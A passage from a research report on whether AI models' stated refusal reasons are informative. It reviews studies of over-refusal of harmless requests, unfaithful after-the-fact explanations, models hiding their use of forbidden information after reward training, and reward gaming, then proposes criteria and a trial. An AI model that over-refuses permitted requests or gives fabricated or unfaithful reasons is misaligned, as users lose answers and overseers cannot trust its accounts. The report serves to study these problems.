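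After reading the explanation, people became much surer of their predictions, but the predictions hardly improved. This is close to what we would expect from an explanation that reassures without informing. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the same question twice, since everyone saw the explanation the second time. A control group that saw the question again without an explanation would have separated the two effects.

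The volunteers' comments help explain the small gain. Volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction.

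The AI readers gained far more than the volunteers did. The AI readers could decline to make a prediction, so part of their gain may have come from being more willing to guess. They also matched the volunteers' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, so they were poor stand-ins for people. The other two studies in the table used only AI readers, so their results may be weak evidence of what a user would learn.

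Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviour that had surprised an AI investigator in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a short program that produced whole numbers from 2 to 11, but said in 26 of 30 replies that they ran from 2 to 9. In the program, two quantities were named "max" and "min" but were not a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies.

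The researchers collected many such experiments and turned them into a prediction test. They asked a model to explain its behaviour, then gave the conversation and the explanation to five other models, which had to predict whether particular edits would change that behaviour. Explanations from two Qwen models didn't improve the predictions of any of the five models.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained the Qwen models on the investigator's reports, which listed the causes of each behaviour and the experiments that supported them. The new explanations helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest. They made confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Strong readers could already predict well from the conversation alone, so believing a false claim was more likely to make their predictions worse.

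Another of the researchers' experiments shows that training can teach a model to give a plausible reason without teaching it when that reason applies. The models judged who was in the wrong in a personal dispute after the user had stated an opinion. Untrained models almost never admitted that the user's opinion had influenced them. After training, the smaller Qwen model cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where it had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of the cases where it hadn't, so a user would have learned almost nothing about whether the opinion had mattered.

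Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A heart disease prediction rests on a short list of visible facts, and a sensible explanation identifies which ones matter. Most such predictions are also unsurprising. In the conversations, the cause could be any phrase in a long text, and the researchers had selected behaviour that was hard to anticipate. If two names misled a model and it didn't detect their effect, it is unlikely to be able to explain the mistake.

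Refusals could resemble either task. When an assistant correctly refuses to give a child's dosing times because of a rule about age, the child's age is an obvious feature of the request, and the assistant may well name it as the reason. A mistaken refusal is more like the program with misleading names, because an incidental word may have caused it. If so, stated reasons will be least reliable for the refusals that users most need to question. Nobody has tested this directly, but the balloon example is consistent with it.

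Two other studies suggest that the result also depends on the subject and the kind of explanation. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo to explain how it summarised news and answered medical questions. They then measured how much of what a reader would expect from the explanation appeared in the model's responses to similar inputs. The share was 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical advice, which can depend on small details of a patient's symptoms. The medical figures are less certain, because the program that split explanations into separate claims did so correctly only 57% of the time. The study had no comparison without explanations, so none of these figures show how much the explanations improved readers' predictions.

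In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared the step-by-step reasoning that three small models wrote before an answer to the explanations they wrote after it. The models answered questions about a passage of text, and an AI reader predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The explanations raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while the reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. Much of the larger gain came from information about the passage, since one model's reasoning also helped to predict the other models' answers.

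Hong and Roth also found a gain of 10 to 17 points when a plain template quoted the sentence that had most influenced the model's answer, but only about 2 points when another model turned the evidence into more natural prose. A developer who polishes the wording of refusal reasons could similarly make them more pleasant to read but less useful.

Some of the questions had no answer in the passage, so the models could decline to answer them. This is the closest these studies come to a refusal for lack of knowledge. One question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The model's reasoning pointed this out, and the AI reader correctly predicted that the model would decline. In another case, the reasoning led the reader to predict a refusal, but the model answered.

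### How refusals arise

The reasoning a model writes before its reply can affect whether it refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this in four openly available reasoning models with 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then five replies from each. They scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

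If the models decided whether to refuse before they started reasoning, the outcome would not depend on which piece of reasoning a reply followed. If instead half of the pieces always led to a refusal and the others always led to compliance, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, would be 0.5 across all the replies but 0 among replies that followed the same piece. In all four models, many requests showed this kind of drop, though usually a smaller one. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was nearly certain once the reasoning was complete, with an average standard deviation of 0.003.

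The researchers then examined 32 requests per model where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules, reached a decision gradually. A smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 often decided in its first sentence. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes.

The reasoning is therefore part of the cause of a refusal, so it is a better source of faithful reasons than an explanation written afterwards. But the arguments in it may not decide the outcome. If chance wording in the first sentence does, the model may still give a sensible account of the harm, and a user who reads that account will not learn why the same request might succeed on another attempt. The researchers selected these requests for their unstable outcomes, so most refusals are probably less arbitrary.

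Training data also affects what triggers a refusal. Kim and Kim took models with no previous safety training and trained them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with suitable replies. In some versions, the replies contained a standard refusal sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason, while other versions used only the sentence or only the reason. The researchers also compared reasons that named the requested action with generic ones that referred to "such a request".

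The table shows how often two of the models answered harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them. Each range covers two sets of test questions.

| What the training replies contained | Llama: harmful | Llama: harmless | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 2–3% | 44–48% | 1–5% | 53–56% |
| Refusal sentence and reason | 2% | 39–41% | 0–1% | 49–55% |
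| Reason only | 2–6% | 60–71% | 4–6% | 75–77% |
| Reason only, generic | 2–3% | 60–66% | 3–4% | 69–79% |
| Reason only, naming the action | 4–5% | 72–80% | 6–8% | 83–85% |

Models trained on reasons alone made far fewer mistaken refusals. Kim and Kim describe these models as comparably safe, which is fair for Llama but slightly overstates Mistral's safety. When trained on reasons alone that named the action, Mistral answered 6% to 8% of harmful requests, compared with at most 1% when the training replies contained both a refusal sentence and a reason. On four tests with trickier harmful requests, training on reasons alone was about as safe as training on both.

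The researchers think that a fixed sentence encourages a model to rely on superficial signs of danger. They looked at which words in harmless requests most affected how the Llama model began its reply. After training with both the sentence and the reason, a risky-sounding word had the most effect in 48 of 79 requests from one test set. After training with reasons alone, a risky-sounding word never had the most effect, and words related to the user's meaning nearly always did.

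In another experiment, Kim and Kim put the refusal sentence only in training replies to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model later answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% after training on reasons alone. The effect was weaker for some other words. With "money", for example, the model answered 36% of the harmless requests, but versions trained to associate the sentence with different words also answered only 42%, a difference of three questions out of 50.

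Even when every safety example began with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, Llama answered only 44% to 46% of the harmless requests. Repeating the same opening therefore seems to contribute to the problem, along with the words of refusal.

These causes are very different from the reasons users read in a refusal. The balloon refusal came from a version of Llama trained on both refusal sentences and reasons. The refusal mentioned possible harm, but not the phrase "blow up" or the repetitive sentences in the training data. Training on reasons alone might produce more faithful explanations, because the model would not start with a standard opening that commits it to refusing before it processes the request. Kim and Kim measured only which requests the models answered, so this is a guess. Their models were also small, and companies train their assistants on far more than 256 safety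 examples.

### No direct test of refusal reasons yet

No published study seems to apply either test to the reasons models give for refusing. The closest work, *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), tests whether models can predict their own refusals. Gondil showed four models 300 requests, along with reworded versions, and asked them whether they would refuse each one. Gondil then sent the same requests in new conversations and compared the predictions with what the models did.

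Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted whether it would refuse a request 95.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. The models distinguished well between requests they would refuse and requests they would answer, with a d' of 2.4 to 3.5. But accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused only some of the time. GPT-5.2 expressed the highest level of confidence in 80% of its wrong predictions.

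These results suggest that models have some information about their own limits that they could pass on to users. However, many of the requests were obviously harmless or obviously harmful, so a rough sense of danger would have been enough to predict most outcomes. A request whose refusal surprises the user is more likely to be near the limit, where the models' predictions were worst. And a model that correctly predicts a refusal may still give the wrong reason for it.

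*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) tested more general statements by asking models to state their safety policies, then sending them test requests in new conversations that didn't mention those policies. This can reveal a gap between a model's stated rules and its behaviour, but a model could describe its rules accurately and still misapply one of them to the carer's question.

A separate 2025 benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* but unrelated to the biology prompts, nearly runs the first test in reverse by altering questions so that a particular kind of refusal becomes the right response. For example, one question gives a car's price as $35,000 and asks whether the car is expensive, without any prices for comparison. The benchmark tests whether the model recognises the problem, but not whether the problem is why it refuses. A researcher could test that by adding typical car prices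 and asking again, then adding an irrelevant sentence instead as a control.

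## Criteria and a trial for informative refusal reasons

A refusal reason can be specific but false, or true but useless to the reader, so no single test can show that it is informative. The table lists five criteria that address these problems separately. They are this report's own synthesis of the research on explanations, not an established standard, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Criterion | What it requires |
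|---|---|
| Specific | The reason is untrue of some similar request that the assistant would grant |
| Faithful | Changing what the reason cites changes the decision |
| Predictive | Readers foresee decisions on similar requests better than they would without the reason |
| Discriminating | People accept mistaken refusals less often than right ones, by a wider margin than after a bare refusal |
| Usable | The user's next step succeeds more often |

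Researchers can check the first two criteria without recruiting any users, but the other three depend on how people respond.

Read literally, the first criterion would count "I am unable to assist with this" as specific, because it is untrue of every request that the assistant would grant. The criterion must therefore also require that readers can tell whether the reason applies to another request without already knowing whether the assistant would answer it. The carer can tell whether a question is about a two-year-old, but not whether the assistant is "unable to assist with" it. "This goes against our policies" fails for the same reason, and would also fail under Regulation B, the US rule that requires lenders to give specific reasons.

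Faithfulness is a matter of degree because a model may answer a request on one attempt and refuse it on the next. As Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out, even removing a comma can change a model's output. Researchers should therefore send each version of a request many times and compare the relevant change with an irrelevant one:

effect = share answered after changing what the reason cites − share answered after an irrelevant change

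Suppose the assistant answers 17 of 20 messages when the child's age is changed to thirty, and 2 of 20 when only the child's name is changed. The effect is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, which is good evidence that the age mattered.

Herrewijnen and colleagues come closest to proposing these criteria. They argue in an opinion paper that a model's explanations should be both faithful and helpful for making decisions, and that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They leave out simulatability because they think it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. But an explanation can help people predict a model's behavior without being faithful, for example by mentioning facts that any competent model would use. This is a good reason to test simulatability and faithfulness separately.

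### The criteria in the medicine example

The next table applies the criteria to the four versions of the carer's refusal. The last three columns are predictions about readers, which only an experiment could confirm.

| What follows "I can't help with that" | Specific | Faithful | Predictive | Discriminating | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No reason to test | No reason to test | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
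| "because I am unable to assist with this." | Fails | Cites nothing to change | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| "because your safety matters." | Fails | Cites nothing to change | Misleads her about the adult question | No gain | May cost her an answer |
| The reason that cites the child's age | Passes | Passes if changing the age changes the decision | Gain | Gain if the assistant has the age wrong | Gain if she corrects the age or asks about herself |

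The reason that cites the child's age would be more useful if it gave the exact cutoff, but a model may not know its own cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then to change the facts so that they would make the opposite prediction. When any change would do, 97% of the changes to the income questions worked. When the researchers asked for the smallest such change, only 36% worked, because the models usually changed too little.

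Without further instruction, the models often made much larger changes than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one it would value above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time. The researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, and 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording, so inconsistency does not explain the failures.

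These models are old, and predicting incomes differs from refusing requests. Still, the results suggest that an assistant should contrast the refused request with a clear case, such as an adult, and state an exact cutoff only if the developer's written rule contains one. A wrong cutoff would mislead the carer about the requests closest to the limit, where she most needs help.

### A trial with four arms

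To test whether a reason informs people, a trial should compare it with no reason, an empty reason and a false reason that sounds just as specific. The three reasons in the table each have 31 words.

| Arm | What follows "I can't help with that." |
|---|---|
| No reason | Nothing |
| Placebic reason | "I don't help with this request, because it is one of the requests that I am not able to help with. For other requests I could give you the usual help." |
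| True specific reason | "I don't give dosing times for a two-year-old, because the safe gap depends on the child's weight and the exact products. For an adult I could tell you the usual gap." |
| False specific reason | "I don't give dosing times for products from different brands, because the safe gap depends on how each company makes them. For one brand I could tell you the usual gap." |

The placebic arm separates the effect of a reason's content from the effect of seeing more words. The false arm shows whether people benefit from the truth of a reason or only respond to its detail. All four arms should end with the same suggestion to ask a pharmacist, so that the effect of the referral isn't attributed to the reason.

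The three reasons should match in fluency and politeness as well as length. Rastogi kept the relevant and irrelevant sentences within 20% of each other in length, but the difference in how natural they sounded still complicated the results. People outside the trial should rate the reasons for both qualities beforehand, and the researchers should rewrite any that stand out.

Each participant should see only one kind of reason, because an empty reason looks worse beside a good one. Within each arm, everyone should see both correct and mistaken refusals. The researchers can write these in pairs that differ in one fact. In one version, the carer's only child is two. In the other, she asks about a seven-year-old and mentions his two-year-old brother, and the assistant confuses them. The "true" reason is the same in both versions because it accurately reports the age the assistant relied on.

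Nahar and colleagues offer a good model for presenting the refusals. They prepared all the replies in advance, displayed them as if the assistant were typing, and rotated the refusals across the questions. Their higher refusal rate was four in 18 replies, based on a test in which one model had refused 23.4% of harmless prompts. A new trial could use the same rate, with two correct and two mistaken refusals per person. Researchers should use invented medicines and explain the deception afterwards, so that no participant leaves with a false belief about a real drug.

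### Identifying mistaken refusals

For the trial, researchers need to know which refusals are mistaken. They could start with collections of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as the XSTest-Safe and OKTest sets that Kim and Kim used, and send them to a real assistant. Kim and Kim told their human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. That rule is sensible for finding refusals, but the trial should include only open ones, since a hidden refusal gives people nothing to accept or reject.

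Two raters should then decide independently whether the developer's published rules allow an answer. They shouldn't see the assistant's reason, which might persuade them too. OpenAI said an earlier version of its Model Spec was meant to cover all the reasons its models should refuse, so such a document is a reasonable standard. The raters must use the version that applied to the model they are testing. If a refusal cites inability, they can check whether the system completes the same task on other attempts. If it cites a lack of knowledge, they can check whether the system gives the correct answer when pressed.

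Researchers also need to establish why the assistant refused before they can write a true reason, and they can use the faithfulness test to do this. The test will exclude many refusals. Rastogi's checks left only 32% to 44% of the attempted questions, depending on the design, and the remaining questions were not typical of the full set. A trial built on refusals with one clear cause will probably make reasons look more useful than they are in daily use.

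The trial should include wrong ages, misunderstood keywords and mistaken judgements of harm, and report results for each kind of mistake separately, because users can check the first two far more easily. If it used only wrong ages, it would mainly show that people notice errors about facts they already know, such as their children's ages.

### Measuring the results

Participants should decide whether to accept each refusal or challenge it, with a small bonus for challenging a mistaken one and an equal penalty for challenging a correct one. They then gain on average by challenging a refusal if it is more likely than not to be mistaken. This gives them a reason to think about the refusal, which a satisfaction rating does not.

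To test whether a reason helps people predict the assistant's behaviour, the trial could ask participants to guess what it would do with several similar requests, first after seeing only the refusal and again after seeing the reason. Participants given no reason should also guess twice, because a second look may help by itself. The gain from seeing a reason may be small. In Mayne and colleagues' study of explanations and model behaviour, explanations raised AI readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and people may gain less.

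A usability test has to let participants take a real next step, such as correcting a fact, rewording the request, trying another source or giving up. Participants succeed if they get the answer after a mistaken refusal, or if they find a suitable source after a correct one without wasting several messages on the assistant.

The researchers should also record satisfaction, but only to find out whether a reason reassures people. They could measure how strongly each participant dislikes uncertainty, because in Nahar's experiment people who received reasons were more satisfied overall only if they had an average or strong dislike of it. That comparison covered answers as well as refusals, so it is only a hint about who finds refusal reasons reassuring.

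### A worked example with invented numbers

The acceptance rates in this table are invented. The last two columns show discrimination (d') and general willingness to accept (c), the measures used in the experiments on AI answers. A lower c means people accept more readily.

| Arm | Right refusals accepted | Mistaken refusals accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
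| Placebic reason | 80% | 72% | 0.26 | −0.71 |
| True specific reason | 80% | 35% | 1.23 | −0.23 |
| False specific reason | 82% | 74% | 0.27 | −0.78 |

In this example, the placebic reason makes people much more willing to accept refusals but no better at telling right refusals from mistaken ones. The true specific reason also raises acceptance of right refusals by 20 points, but it lowers acceptance of mistaken ones by 15. A developer who looked only at right refusals would see no difference between these two reasons. The false specific reason persuades slightly more people than the placebic one and informs them no better.

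As in the experiments on AI answers, the share of mistakes affects how good each reason looks. If half of the refusals are mistaken, people judge 55% of refusals correctly with no reason, 54% with the placebic reason and 72.5% with the true one. If only one in ten is mistaken, the figures are 59%, 74.8% and 78.5%, so the placebic reason seems nearly as good as the true one.

With 300 people in each arm, the trial would collect 600 judgements of right refusals and 600 of mistaken ones per arm. The difference in d' between the placebic arm and the arm without a reason would have a standard error of about 0.11, or a little more if each person's judgements are correlated. That is precise enough to rule out changes in discrimination larger than roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The trial needs this precision to test the claim that placebic reasons make no difference to judgement, because a nonsignificant result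 from a small trial couldn't support it.

The invented gain of nearly one point of d' from the true reason is probably optimistic. Adding sources to Theta's answers raised d' by about 0.5, and sources are easier to check than most refusal reasons. A gain of 0.5 would still be more than four standard errors in a trial of this size.

### Preference and effectiveness

A 2026 experiment on contrastive explanations shows why the trial should measure preference separately from everything else. A contrastive explanation gives only the reasons a system did one thing rather than another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of a robot that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. If someone asks why the robot didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two parts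 remain: it had its own card, and it prefers to use it.

Participants read three scenarios about a search-and-rescue drone and three about a robot making pancakes. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. At the end, everyone said whether they preferred the full or the contrastive explanation for each scenario.

People preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the pancake scenarios and the full one in the third. For the drone, they preferred the full explanation in one scenario and had no clear preference in the others. Yet people who had received contrastive explanations trusted both systems about half a point more on a five-point scale than people who had received full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.04 for the drone). Winikoff concludes that people don't consistently prefer the more effective explanation.

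"Effective" has a limited meaning here because Winikoff measured people's trust, their sense of how well they understood the system, and their confidence that it had acted correctly. Both systems were trustworthy, so participants had no mistakes to catch, and an explanation that merely reassured them could have produced the same result. Compared with no explanation, contrastive explanations did not significantly raise trust, and in two scenarios full explanations lowered confidence that the system had acted correctly.

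The analysis covers 104 of the 161 people who responded. Winikoff excluded 27 of the others because their answers to two sets of questions about trust conflicted. Removing so many people on the basis of the main outcome makes the drone result in particular look fragile.

In the third pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to throwing it in the air, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people disliked the explanation because they had never expected the robot to throw the pancake. A refusal that mentions adults could similarly be unhelpful to a carer whose next question is about a nine-year-old. The most useful contrast is with a request the user might make.

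The explanations users prefer are sometimes also the useful ones. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), users gave higher ratings to reasoning that led other models to the same answer. But the comparison covered only four combinations of models, and models can agree on a wrong answer.

An experiment with chess puzzles suggests also testing people after the explanations have stopped. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a program recommended moves during practice. One group read empty explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", another read useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and a third read none. During practice, the group with empty explanations did significantly better than the group with none. In a later test without help, it had the lowest average score, 0.102, compared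 with 0.110 for no explanations and 0.129 for useful ones. It differed significantly only from the group with useful explanations.

The three groups were about equally satisfied. The test results are less reliable than they look, because the researchers kept only 208 of 371 attempts and removed those that were unfinished, very slow or full of errors. But in the later pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, satisfaction also did not distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. A refusal trial could end with several requests for which the assistant gives no reasons, to test whether people have learned where the limit is.

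### Specific reasons and misuse

A more precise description of an assistant's limit may be more helpful to someone trying to get past it, depending on what the description reveals. "I don't give instructions for making nerve agents" is specific, but an attacker learns nothing new from it. After reading "I would answer if you were a nurse", anyone can falsely claim to be one. "The third step is what makes this dangerous" could itself be harmful information.

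A developer can compare the benefits and harms of giving specific reasons for refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving them in 10,000 refusals about medicines leads users to correct 500 more mistaken refusals but also lets five more people obtain something harmful. The specific reasons are worthwhile if each harmful success does less than 100 times as much harm as a correction does good. For weapons, they might lead to 20 more corrections and one more harmful success, with a harm millions of times greater than the benefit of a correction, so no sensible developer would give them.

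Predictability and security can go together. Askell and Carlsmith write that clear rules are more predictable than case-by-case judgement and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. A fixed rule against certain weapons, for example, can be both public and firm. Anthropic still generally prefers judgement because rules work badly in unforeseen cases, and it accepts some loss of predictability as a result. An assistant built this way may do worse on the predictive criterion even when its reasons are honest, because one sentence can't convey everything it weighed.

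Where misuse could cause severe harm, the specific criterion should be relaxed, and the predictive criterion should cover only the broad subject of the limit. The faithful criterion still applies, because a developer can withhold the true reason without inventing another. The discriminating criterion is still useful for measuring what honest users lose through secrecy. The usability criterion needs an extra condition, because an attacker's next step may also succeed more often, so researchers should measure success separately for people with harmless and harmful aims.

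### Tact and unread reasons

Users may value a kind refusal even if they learn nothing from it. Li and colleagues draw on linguistic research into "face", the self-image that people try to maintain in conversation. A refusal threatens the wish to be valued and to act freely, so people usually soften it with an apology or a sympathetic remark. This isn't deceptive, since "I'm sorry, I know this is worrying" may comfort the carer without misleading her about the limit.

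All five criteria still hold despite this objection, because none requires a cold reply. However, a user's gratitude for a kind tone is not evidence that the reason was informative. A larger trial could add a tactful phrase to half of the refusals in every arm and measure its effect separately. Tact may improve usability if users who feel insulted leave before they reach the useful part of the reply.

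Inattention is more damaging. Suppose that only 40% of people read the true, specific reason in the worked example, and the rest respond to it as they would to a placebic one. People still accept 80% of right refusals, but they now accept 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 72%, or about 57%, of mistaken ones. With a bare refusal, they would accept only 50% of mistaken ones. With these numbers, about 60% of people would have to read the reason for it to lower acceptance of mistaken refusals below that 50%.

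The specific and faithful criteria remain valid when people ignore the reason, because they don't depend on readers. The other three remain valid only if researchers include everyone who received the reason in the results, whether or not they read it. Analysing only attentive people would make reasons look better than they are. Developers can help by putting the decisive fact first and not repeating a reason the user already knows. In their chess study, Shymanski and colleagues similarly say that a self-driving car need not explain the same detour every day.

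### Training models to meet the criteria

If developers reward models for informative reasons, the models may learn to earn the reward without giving such reasons. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied a model that had to solve maths problems without consulting a list of solutions in its prompt. When the researchers used a reward model to select the best of 16 replies, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of replies in which the model admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

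Some of the gain in accuracy may come from choosing better replies. But the researchers also trained models on the reward models' preferences, in this task and in another where the model was supposed to ignore stereotypes about professions. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden information affected the answers more after training, without a matching rise in how often the models admitted using it. The reward model received only the text, so it could not penalise a false account of how the model reached its answer. A reward for specific-sounding refusal reasons would have the same weakness.

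Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by also giving the reward model evidence of whether the answer changed when the forbidden information was removed. For refusals, developers could give the reward model the results of the faithfulness test. The test requests would have to look natural, because Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models may exploit hidden patterns in artificial ones.

Training models directly to give reasoning that predicts their answers has had uneven results. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models when another model could use their reasoning to predict their answers to altered questions. Some questions contained a hint, such as the user's opinion. On one set of logic questions, the share of hint-influenced answers that the other model could identify rose from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms.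 When asked whether a woman had wronged her husband by eating his doughnut, one trained model openly wrote that it would adjust its reply to match the user's view.

The gain was only about two percentage points for more general changes to the questions, and the researchers saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. Hints that an answer was wrong also remained difficult. A model trained to explain one cause of its refusals might therefore still fail to explain others.

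On two of the four sets of general questions, prediction improved because the models' answers changed, while their reasoning did not improve. Similarly, an assistant could refuse every medical question and explain, "I don't answer medical questions." That reason would be specific, faithful and highly predictive, but the assistant would have become less useful. Developers should therefore keep the refusal rules fixed while they train the assistant to give better reasons, and check whether mistaken refusals increase.

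The specific criterion is the easiest to satisfy without informing anyone, since a model can invent details. The faithful and predictive criteria remain reliable if researchers test them on new kinds of altered requests and check that the refusals themselves haven't changed. The discriminating and usable criteria are the hardest to game because they depend on independent labels and on what happens to users afterwards. These two are also the most expensive to measure, so developers will be tempted to skip them and train on the others.

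### When to give no reason

When an assistant can't safely give the true reason for a refusal, or doesn't know it, saying only that it can't help is better than giving a vague reason. The airline's assistant, for example, can only guess why it mustn't discuss the weather. If it shared its guess, a passenger could draw the wrong conclusion about what else it will discuss, even though the guess might sound more helpful than no reason.

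If the vague reason is merely empty, the choice between it and a bare refusal depends on how much harm each error does. In the worked example, a placebic reason makes people accept 22 more of every 100 mistaken refusals than a bare refusal does, but it also prevents 20 pointless challenges per 100 right ones. If one refusal in ten is mistaken, that comes to 2.2 more lost answers and 18 fewer pointless challenges per 100 refusals. The bare refusal is then better if losing an answer is more than about eight times as bad for the user as making a pointless challenge. That could easily be true for a carer who needs medical information, though the placebic reason may do no harm to someone who wanted a limerick.

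A refusal that gives no reason must still be open about being a refusal. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude shouldn't deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is the best it can do, and Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers this a good rule for people too. "I won't help with this part, and I can't explain why here" doesn't tell the carer about the limit, but she knows that she still needs an answer and can ask a pharmacist. A vague warning is worth adding only if it could change what she does next. "Too small a gap could harm your child" doesn't explain where the assistant's limit lies, but it might stop her from guessing.
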